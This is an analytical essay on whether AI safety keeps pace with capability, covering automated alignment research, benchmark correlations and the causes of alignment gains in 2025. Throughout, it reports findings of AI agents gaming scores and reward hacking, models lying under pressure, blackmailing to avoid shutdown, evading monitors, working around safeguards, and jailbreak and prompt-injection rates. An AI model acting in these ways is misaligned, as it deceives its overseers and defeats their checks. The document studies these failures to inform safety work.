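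Leike thinks this researcher is "in sight", partly because he believes models became much better aligned during 2025. That year Claude took over almost all of his team's research coding and most of its transcript reading, and passed the team's brainstorming interview for researchers.

In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If output is proportional to staff, and the managers named the most they would give up, the tools were raising output by about 11% to 33%. Models have improved since, but the tools were then far from replacing the researchers.

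### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes a contest between two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI systems help developers build still better ones. In the safety loop, people use AI systems they can already trust to improve safety, which lets them safely use more capable systems to improve it further. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or help people restrain it. If only the capability loop speeds up, and safety research still depends on slow and scarce human labour, Carlsmith expects disaster unless the problem turns out to be fairly easy or developers hold back.

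In his account, the safety loop happens only if people direct AI labour towards it, and he lists inadequate investment among his main worries. Automated alignment research is therefore deliberate progress, even though greater capability makes it cheaper, and a forecaster who counts on it should say who will pay for it.

Carlsmith quotes a complaint that Leahy and colleagues made about such plans in 2024: "Somewhere along the story, alignment gets implicitly solved". Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour now, but the complaint is fair when a plan mentions automated research without saying how it will work.

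#### An example of unequal speed-up

AI can speed up both kinds of research and still leave safety further behind. Suppose AI makes the automatable part of research *s* times faster, while a share *h* of the original working time still depends on people. The whole field then speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

A capability project that used to need 100 days takes 19 if people still have to do 10 days of the work and AI does the other 90 days' work in 9. That is about 5.3 times faster. If people have to do 40 days of the work in a 100-day safety project, and AI does the rest at the same tenfold speed, the project takes 46 days, which is only about 2.2 times faster.

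| Share of work that AI can't speed up | AI does the rest 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (capability, in this example) | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 40% (safety, in this example) | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |

These figures, including the 10% and 40%, are illustrative rather than measured. If safety research had been keeping up until then, a year at these speeds would produce 5.3 years' worth of capability research at the old pace and 2.2 years' worth of safety research. Faster AI would widen the gap because safety research is already close to its ceiling, which depends on the share of work that people still have to do. Leike told Filan that he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of tasks, which would raise the ceiling to a hundredfold or a thousandfold speed-up.

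#### Who gets the computing power

Leike also gave Filan a reason to expect the opposite imbalance. Far more people work on capability than on alignment, so if AI helps both groups equally, the smaller one gains more. This is true if each group gets the same amount of AI labour. For example, if 1,000 people work on capability and 100 on alignment, and each group gains AI labour worth another 1,000 people, the ratio of capability to alignment labour falls from 10:1 to less than 2:1. But if laboratories divide AI labour in proportion to existing staff, the ratio stays at 10:1.

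So the argument depends on how laboratories allocate computing power. In the best-known promise about this, OpenAI said it would give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023, spread over four years. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never got it, citing half a dozen sources familiar with its work. In his follow-up essay on automated alignment research, Carlsmith says he has no "fancy" answer to shortages of time, money and computing power, and that people simply have to provide these resources.

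### What AI researchers have managed so far

Some alignment research needs too little computing power for that to be the main obstacle. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

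Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem, built the datasets and scoring system, and written code for the existing methods. They also gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to start from. Without those directions, agents soon converged on a few ideas and scored lower.

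Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on new tasks, and one failed on computer code. When they applied a leading method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise, though they suspect they didn't set it up well. The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, an agent could submit both possible answers to a test question and learn the right one by seeing which raised its score.

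That August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported an experiment closer to everyday alignment work. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The agents had up to 48 hours per fault to invent training methods and try them on small open models. Their best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

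For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers tackled, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the researchers couldn't, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, so people may contribute little to problems like these beyond supplying the problem and the tests.

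Chen and colleagues then tested whether one model could align a more capable one, as Leike's plan requires. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general capability index. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an automated safety audit, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

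That is the best evidence so far that the safety loop can work. It is still early, because Sonnet 5 was optimizing the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the early version of Opus had already received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Another version of their paper is more modestly titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The limit to "well-characterized" failures matters because agents that work by raising a score can't fix a fault that nobody has learned to measure.

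AI agents do much worse at research when there is no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. One, by a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and extra credits for running experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

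The agents handled almost all the engineering by themselves, including hundreds of experiments, but they showed poor judgement. They rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small datasets, and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. They also left more than half of their AI budget unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the results, but a run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with stronger models.

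*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found a similar division of labour at the end of October. When people and AI agents created benchmarks together, people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. People also supplied the benchmarks in both Anthropic experiments, so AI's successes there depended on the part of the work that it does least well.

### Judging research that has no score

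This weakness could hurt safety research more than capability research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that capability researchers can usually measure what they are trying to improve. Alignment researchers can't release a possibly dangerous model to see whether it does serious harm. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how informative those are. People often judge such questions badly, and training an AI system on their approval can teach it to make the mistakes they miss.

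Leike says his team worked on hard tasks of this kind for much of 2025 without much progress, and he doesn't really know why. He suggests that researchers could get around the problem by training models on examples of good research judgement, or by letting AI try many ideas and keep the best. He also says that researchers have already found measures for some areas, including those in the two Anthropic experiments, and that judgement takes up only a very small part of his team's time.

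The point about time is weaker than it sounds. If judgement takes 5% of researchers' time and AI can't help with it, research can become at most 20 times faster. The time spent on judgement would also grow if AI produced many more results for people to assess. Letting AI try everything only helps if someone can recognize a good result.

Carlsmith has a better reply, which is that much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, and people have a good record of evaluating that. He worries more about conceptual work, where people can only think and argue, such as identifying dangers that nobody can yet test for. He would automate the testable research first, then use it to improve tools for examining a model's internal workings and other methods for checking the rest. He is cautiously optimistic that this can produce a trustworthy AI researcher without major conceptual advances.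 The plan still needs enough time to do the work in that order.

Models may be able to learn some research judgement from experience. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) gave models lessons from past experiments and asked them to predict which new ones would work. The evaluation drew on more than 2,600 experimental records. The lessons raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27, where 1 means perfect agreement. With the lessons, the best improvement that AI agents found in a fixed number of experiments was up to 15.8% larger. However, the experiments covered standard stages of building and running models and had measurable results, so this kind of judgement would speed up capability research too.

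### Errors that every copy shares

Scientists often catch one another's mistakes because different groups think differently. A reader's reply to *Alignment is not solved* points out that a field that relied on copies of one model, or on closely related models, would lose much of this protection. The copies share their training, so they may all make the same mistake and fail to notice it.

Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a new model is safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all rest on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as one in five. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that a safety assessment could go badly wrong in this way even if each paper states its own uncertainty correctly.

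Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. That would catch one-off errors, but not an error that every copy repeats. The UK researchers suggest mapping which pieces of evidence depend on one another, and having AI periodically condense a large body of research into a few new results that people can check. They also propose planting errors in research papers to see which ones reviewers catch.

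AI reviewers can't yet be relied on for this job. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current research agents aren't good enough at locating where an agent has gamed its task. Chen and colleagues did detect cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed, and none of the methods they reported came from a confirmed case of cheating. But they note their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

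### If the skills arrive in the wrong order

Carlsmith also worries that AI may learn to automate capability research well before it can do much for safety. Leike anticipated something like this in 2023, when he told Filan that the field as a whole would get very good at automating the design and running of experiments, and that the alignment team's job was to automate the rest, such as deciding which experiments would improve human oversight of AI. The results from Kirgis and colleagues fit that order so far.

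But capability research also needs judgement. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended research and how much is improving known scores. If most of it is open-ended, poor judgement will hold back both loops, and the gap between them will be smaller than in the illustrative example.

Leike's other reply is that training a large new model takes months, during which the current one can work on safety. Carlsmith would try to lengthen that period. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can greatly improve safety but can't yet overpower humanity, and he thinks a slowdown might be most valuable then. He isn't sure the sweet spot will exist or last long enough to be useful.

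### Signs that the assumption is failing

A laboratory that relies on AI researchers should say in advance which results would make it change its plan. These would be good reasons to do so:

- Methods that AI agents discover on small models keep failing on the models that companies actually release, or their benefits disappear after further training.
- AI agents keep raising scores on known faults, but experts still reject their open-ended alignment research.
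- The share of research time that depends on people falls in capability work but not in safety work.
- Reviewers, with AI help, catch a shrinking share of the errors that testers plant in AI-written research.
- People or unrelated models overturn findings that many copies of the same model had confirmed.
- New kinds of misalignment appear faster than researchers can build tests for them.
- The laboratory gives safety research less computing power than it promised, or won't say how much it gives.

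## Measuring whether safety improves with capability

Forecasters would have good reason to include by-product progress in the baseline if they could show that it is large. The obvious way to look for it is to compare many models and see whether the more capable ones are also safer.

### The *Safetywashing* study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) ran this test on 26 chat models and 27 base models. Base models are trained only to continue text, while chat models are trained further to answer people helpfully.

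They first gave each model a single capability score. They collected its results on 12 benchmarks, from school mathematics to medical exam questions, and put the results on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most, and used each model's value on that combination as its score. The score captured about 71% of the variation in benchmark results among the chat models and 78% among the base models.

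Ren and colleagues then ran safety benchmarks on the same models, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between safety and capability. This correlation is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The researchers treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

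| Kind of safety test | Benchmarks | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Knowledge of ethical norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Questions used in research on supervising stronger AI | GPQA, QuALITY | 0.78, 0.89 |
| Older attacks using altered or tricky text | ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ | 0.82, 0.66, 0.46 |
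| Social bias | Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs, BBQ (ambiguous questions) | 0.33, 0.29, −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Human-written, TAP, GCG | −0.31, −0.43, −0.28 |
| Ethical behaviour in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP (biology, chemistry, cyber) | −0.88, −0.81, −0.86 |

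About half of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined mostly tracked capability. More capable models knew more about ethics but were also more sycophantic, which suggests that knowledge improves with capability more reliably than behaviour does. They offer this distinction tentatively and warn against relying on it without measuring.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of property. A model is well calibrated if, for example, its answers are right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Calibration error had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy in chat models and 0.03 in base models. The Brier score, another common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy in chat models because it adds a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. If one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right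 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second. A developer could report the lower Brier score as a gain in calibration when only accuracy had improved.

### What a high correlation justifies

Suppose a researcher asks for money to raise models' scores on TruthfulQA. Those scores have a correlation of 0.81 with capability, so the next generation of models will probably score higher whether or not anyone funds the work. Under the accounting rule, that gain belongs in *B*, the progress assumed in the baseline. The money would do more good on a problem like sycophancy, which got worse as models got stronger. Ren and colleagues similarly advise researchers to move from properties that improve with capability to problems that will persist in larger models.

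This works only if the benchmark measures the safety property it is meant to measure. Researchers use GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than they do. But a model that answers more of the questions correctly isn't any easier to supervise. A forecaster who expected better oversight because GPQA scores were rising would be mistaking a gain in scientific ability for a gain in safety. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

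Correlation also doesn't measure how much safety changes for a given gain in capability. It would equal 1 even if each stronger model were only slightly safer than the one before, so a forecaster needs to know the rate of change as well.

### Honesty under pressure

A model can know the truth and still say something false, so *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from knowledge. The researchers asked each model neutrally about a fact several times and called the answer it gave consistently its belief. They also put the model in a situation that gave it a reason to say something false about the same fact, such as drafting a press statement. They counted a lie if the model's statement contradicted its belief.

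Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Among ten leading models, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

Anthropic's later models did much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives honesty rates of 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, taken from the Mythos Preview system card (the developer's report on its tests of the model). Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 73%, though on a somewhat different set of examples.

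The trend then reversed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a lower MASK honesty rate for Claude Mythos 5.1 (also released with extra safeguards as Fable 5.1) than for the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. For example, when a developer instructed the model to claim that the moon landing was faked, it recognized in its reasoning that this was false but complied because it judged the harm to be low. The same model's honesty improved in another setting. In a separate automated audit, it was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

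### Resistance to adversarial inputs

Attackers can target a model in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to break its own rules. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while working for another person.

In public competitions, where many people attack the same models, robustness has been only loosely linked to capability. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to attack. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's family and how its developer trained it seemed to matter more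 than its capability.

Anthropic's newer models are much harder to attack on at least one benchmark, a set of 1,804 attacks from such competitions. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, compared with 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

But a fixed list of attacks can give a false sense of security, as Anthropic acknowledges. The company also used an attacking program that had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. With prompt-injection safeguards turned off, it succeeded in 87% of attempts against Fable 5 and 91% against Opus 5, but only 19% against Sonnet 5, a less capable model. The comparison is imperfect because a filter passed some requests to the older Opus 4.8. Some attacks also succeeded when Fable 5 and Opus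 5 answered the requests themselves, however. No attacks succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. The institute tests both models and the safeguards companies put around them, so much of that difference may come from deliberate work on safeguards. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

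### Reward hacking

Two coding benchmarks suggest that reward hacking, such as finding the answer key instead of doing the task, declines as models improve. In *EvilGenie* (2025), models that solved more problems generally cheated less, although o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more on problems with ambiguous instructions. The results don't rule out that models had moved their cheating to harder tasks. *SpecBench* (2026) compared agents' results on tests they could see with their results on hidden tests of the same specification. The gap was smaller for stronger models, but even the strongest did worse on the hidden tests.

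Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, found a rise followed by a sharp fall. They used language models to examine 3,810 successful attempts at agent tasks and decide whether each agent had earned its pass. To count as a violation, an attempt needed evidence that the agent had knowingly cheated in a way meant to affect its grade. These are the shares of passed tasks with a violation on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark:

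| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Opus 4.7) | 73% (Fable 5) | 11% (Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Most of the fall in cheating from Anthropic's Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 remains when Luo and colleagues compare the models on the same tasks. Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that both models passed. Without this check, the fall could have been misleading, because a model that stops cheating on a task it can't solve will fail, and the task then drops out of the count. Luo and colleagues still call their comparisons descriptive, because the models didn't all have the same access to the internet or to the project histories where many agents found the answers.

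Capability rose throughout this period, so it can't explain both the rise and the fall by itself. The training that developers add after pretraining is a likely influence. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), compares that last figure with the 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek turned into R1-Zero through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The survey describes this as suggestive evidence about one family of models and does not infer any general effect of scale.

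### Long tasks and weaker overseers

An agent that can finish a longer task doesn't necessarily behave consistently throughout. If it has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, and the steps are independent, it has about a 10% chance of breaking a rule at least once in 100 steps and a 63% chance in 1,000. As tasks get longer, the chance of breaking a rule at each step has to fall to keep the risk per task the same.

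*AgentPerturb* (2026) tests a related property, how much an agent's performance drops when researchers disturb its interactions. Among ten models, the three most capable lost on average less than half as much performance as the others, but the overall link between capability and performance loss was weak and not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart in capability, yet on one benchmark one lost more than ten times as much performance as the other.

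Researchers could measure how well weaker models oversee stronger ones by having the same overseer supervise increasingly capable models and recording how many planted faults it catches. Greater capability could improve oversight, because a stronger overseer may notice more, or weaken it, because a stronger model may hide more. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

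In an Anthropic experiment, Sonnet 5 produced useful training data that helped align an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. We can't tell from one pair of models whether this gets easier or harder as capability grows.

### The evidence by property

Broader tests of harmful behaviour show little consistent connection between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were to use dangerous capabilities and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would avoid blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios. More capable models did worse among the first 21 tested, with a correlation of −0.44, but the correlation was only −0.16 in a larger group of 40.

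| Property | As capability rises | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ethics and common misconceptions | Improves | Correlations of 0.82 and 0.81 |
| Resistance to older text attacks | Improves | Correlations of 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Calibration | Roughly unchanged | Correlation with accuracy of 0.20 in chat models |
| Avoiding harmful actions in general | Roughly unchanged | Correlations from −0.44 to 0.10, depending on the test and models |
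| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | Worsens | Correlations of −0.81 to −0.88 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | Worsened among 2024 models | Correlation of −0.67, though Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier Claude models |
| Honesty under pressure | Unclear | Worse with scale in 2025, then better and worse again in Claude models |
| Resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection | Unclear | Large gains at some developers, but a weak link with capability |
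| Avoiding reward hacking | Unclear | Better on two benchmarks, a steep rise and fall on another |
| Consistency on long tasks | Unclear | A weak positive link in a related test of ten models |
| Oversight of stronger models by weaker ones | Unclear | One encouraging experiment and some signs that monitoring may get harder |

Each row applies to particular tests, and another test of the same property might give a different result. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks sharing a safety label ranked models less consistently than benchmarks sharing a capability label. Well-made safety tests can produce different rankings because a property such as honesty may have several parts that don't improve together. A forecaster who claims that a property improves by default should therefore name the test.

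### Improvement and required safety

Even if every property in the table improved, the total safety required could rise faster. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, makes this argument. The graphs are "fake" because they illustrate his intuitions, not data.

In March 2026 Barak thought that more capable models were also better aligned on several measures, including how well they followed their developers' written specifications, but that the improvement was too small to match the higher stakes. He listed adversarial attacks, dishonesty and reward hacking as unsolved, and said that models were far from reliable enough for high-stakes uses. The measurements above are more mixed than his steadily rising line for alignment, so his conclusion that progress is insufficient is easier to accept than his premise that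 alignment is improving.

He was encouraged that alignment had kept improving after models passed the point where people could reliably supervise them at scale. He attributed this partly to how little models scheme or collude, which lets developers use models to monitor other models. If models did start scheming, he warned, it would be hard even to measure their alignment. He also rejected leaving the rest of the work to AI, because companies will keep using it for higher-stakes work in the meantime, including capability research.

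Claude Mythos Preview illustrates how alignment and risk can rise together. According to *Section 4a*, another summary of its system card, Anthropic considered it the best-aligned model it had released "by a significant margin". Anthropic also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. It misbehaved less often than earlier models, but could do more damage when it did.

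Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons why risk grows:

- A system that can do more reasoning out of sight is more likely to become seriously misaligned without its developer noticing.
- People use stronger systems more, give them more access and check less of their work, because doing so is productive.
- A stronger system is better at sabotage, at escaping control and at gaining power afterwards.

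The first reason concerns alignment getting worse. The other two raise the level of safety required even if alignment stays the same, and they make small failure rates more important. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards, or launched other agents without permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At that rate, there could be up to 100 cases in a million outputs and 10,000 in 100 million, and the harm from each depends on what the model can access.

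Redwood Research roughly estimates the increase, using a baseline close to Cotra's that assumes everyday safety work but no special effort against hidden misalignment. For AI that makes AI research three times faster, the essay estimates a risk as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The risk rises to about 5% for AI that makes research ten times faster, and to 25% for AI just able to automate it fully. Safety measures would have to remove 95% of the risk at the second stage and 99% at the third to keep it at 0.25%. The essay describes these estimates as very uncertain, but if they are even roughly right, slow improvement in alignment would not be enough.

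### What correlations can't separate

A correlation between capability and safety across models doesn't isolate by-product progress, because the companies that build the strongest models also tend to spend more on safety. Suppose all of one company's models score 90 on a safety test and all of another's score 50. If the first company builds the stronger models, safety will rise with capability in the combined data, even though neither company's models become safer as they become stronger.

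Capability could also look worse for safety than it is if companies train their strongest models more heavily on automatically scored tasks, and so teach them to cheat.

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of this problem. Wang and colleagues had enough data to do this for six developers. The correlation between capability and safety was positive for some and negative for others, averaging −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. Models with similar scores on knowledge tests also differed in safety by developer. However, the data included only a few models from each developer, and correlations based on so few models can be unreliable. For example, Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between two safety benchmarks was −0.64 with seven models and 0.02 with 18.

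Base models offer another partial check, because they haven't had the later training in which developers do much of their alignment work. *Safetywashing* found a correlation of −0.66 between capability and resistance to sycophancy in base models, almost the same as in chat models, so chat training alone doesn't explain why stronger models were more sycophantic. The correlation between capability and TruthfulQA scores in base models was 0.70, which suggests that much of the improvement on that benchmark comes with capability.

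In a more direct experiment, researchers would train models of several sizes on the same data, give them identical safety training and compare them on the same tests. They could then keep the size fixed and vary the safety training. Successive commercial models don't provide these comparisons because developers change the size, data and safety training together.

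## Working out what caused recent gains in alignment

Between May and November 2025, the leading AI models became noticeably better behaved on their developers' tests. Extending that trend into 2027 requires knowing what caused it. The models may have improved because they became more capable, or because developers trained them to stop doing particular things. They may also have improved less than the scores suggest, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than elsewhere. More than one of these explanations can be true, and correlations between capability and safety scores don't distinguish between them.

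### The gains of 2025

Leike describes the trend in *Alignment is not solved*. His team at Anthropic measures alignment mainly by having one model audit another. The auditing model receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the target model to misbehave. A third model reads the record and judges what the target did. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best his team has.

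By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, both released in May. Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time, and GPT-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.5. Other tests and users' impressions also suggested that alignment had improved.

Greater capability alone is a poor explanation for the recent gains in alignment. Developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and several of the first models trained heavily with it cheated on coding tests, lied or deceived people in evaluations. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it earlier in 2025. Early versions of Opus 4 deceived at record rates, and Anthropic removed most of this deception before release. Extra capability is unlikely to account for the drop, because the early and released versions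 were stages of the same model.

Leike's clearest example is agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent works against the people it is supposed to serve, for instance by blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. His team wrote examples of good behaviour for the model to imitate, added relevant situations to its reinforcement learning, and made synthetic data for the system that scores its answers. Starting with Sonnet 4.5, this misbehaviour fell to "essentially 0" on Anthropic's tests and stayed there. Leike concludes that simple interventions are very effective. He adds that it would be just as easy to make an evil version of Claude with the same abilities. That claim is hard to reconcile with the idea that models become aligned simply by becoming more capable.

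A trend that depends on people's work continues only if they keep doing it. Suppose the rate of some misbehaviour halves with each new model, but would fall by only 16% per model without targeted training. After four models, the rate would be a sixteenth of its original level if the training continued, and about half if it stopped. A forecaster who extends the halving includes continued training in the baseline, much as the IPCC's "no policy" scenarios contained policies under other names, according to Romm.

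Safety work may not continue at the same rate. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. This is one former employee's judgement, not a measurement of spending, but a forecaster who extends the trend needs some reason to think Benton is wrong.

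### What "default" includes

The case for alignment by default is better than these objections might suggest. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who writes as agarriga, set it out in November 2025. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he left his AI safety job the next month because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work.

His main argument is that AI models have so far mostly become better at doing what their developers want, even as developers have optimized them more and more heavily. Theorists had long predicted the opposite, that heavy optimization would teach AI systems to pursue goals nobody intended. He thinks models learn what good behaviour is from human text, and that a little further training is enough to get them to behave that way. Each aligned model can then help align the next.

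He offers several pieces of evidence:

- In one well-known test, an AI trading agent makes an illegal trade and hides it. Garriga-Alonso thinks the agent was guessing what its bosses wanted. When researchers changed its instructions to strongly discourage or encourage the behaviour, the rate went to nearly 0% or nearly 100%.
- Cundy and Gleave trained a model against a lie detector that reads its internal activity, and cut its lying from 25% to 5%. They never updated the detector during training, yet it kept working.
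- Models cheat on tasks less than he expected, and each release seems to reduce it.
- Nobody has seen a model's written reasoning contain a plan to take over the world, though he doubts that models can yet hide one there.

The first point is strong evidence that current models respond to clear instructions. The claim about cheating has held up less well, because Luo and colleagues later found that cheating rose steeply on one software benchmark in mid-2026 before falling again. The lie detector is an example of deliberate progress, since two researchers built it and trained a model with it.

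His evidence on jailbreaks is the most useful for separating causes. FAR.AI, a safety research organization where he used to work, found that larger models are not consistently harder to attack unless developers give them explicit safety training. But larger models do learn more from each example in that training. Garriga-Alonso calls the overall result "basically a wash". It also shows how capability can make safety work more productive without replacing it. These invented figures illustrate the difference:

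| Share of attacks that succeed | Without safety training | With safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 40% | 20% |
| Larger model | 40% | 8% |

Companies usually release only the trained versions, so outsiders would see a fall from 20% to 8% and might credit the fall to capability. If the developer skipped the training, the larger model would be back at 40%. A forecaster could reasonably expect safety training to become more effective as models grow, but could predict the 8% only by assuming that someone does the training.

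Garriga-Alonso wants developers to do "all the obvious things" for alignment and to watch for warning signs. Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, also expects people to test AI systems and patch particular problems. Both argue that ordinary effort will be enough. They may be right, but progress from ordinary effort is still deliberate.

Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. This is close to a frozen baseline, so the estimate doesn't depend on the 2025 trend continuing, but it does depend on today's alignment techniques working reasonably well in much stronger systems.

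### What the good behaviour hasn't tested

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, doubts that alignment has been properly tested yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned, but notes that people can still read what these models do and judge whether it was acceptable. He expects alignment to become hard when systems do things too complicated for people to check, which they have barely begun to do.

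In early 2024, Hubinger listed three ways that training might produce a dangerously misaligned model and estimated the probability that each would be catastrophic. Almost two years later, he reviewed what had happened.

| Possible cause | Estimate in early 2024 | Hubinger's later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce a misaligned model | 5–10% | Held up through much larger models and mostly not a problem, so now 1–5% |
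| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Heavy training on long real-world tasks rewards gaining resources and power | 20–25% | Not yet meaningfully encountered |

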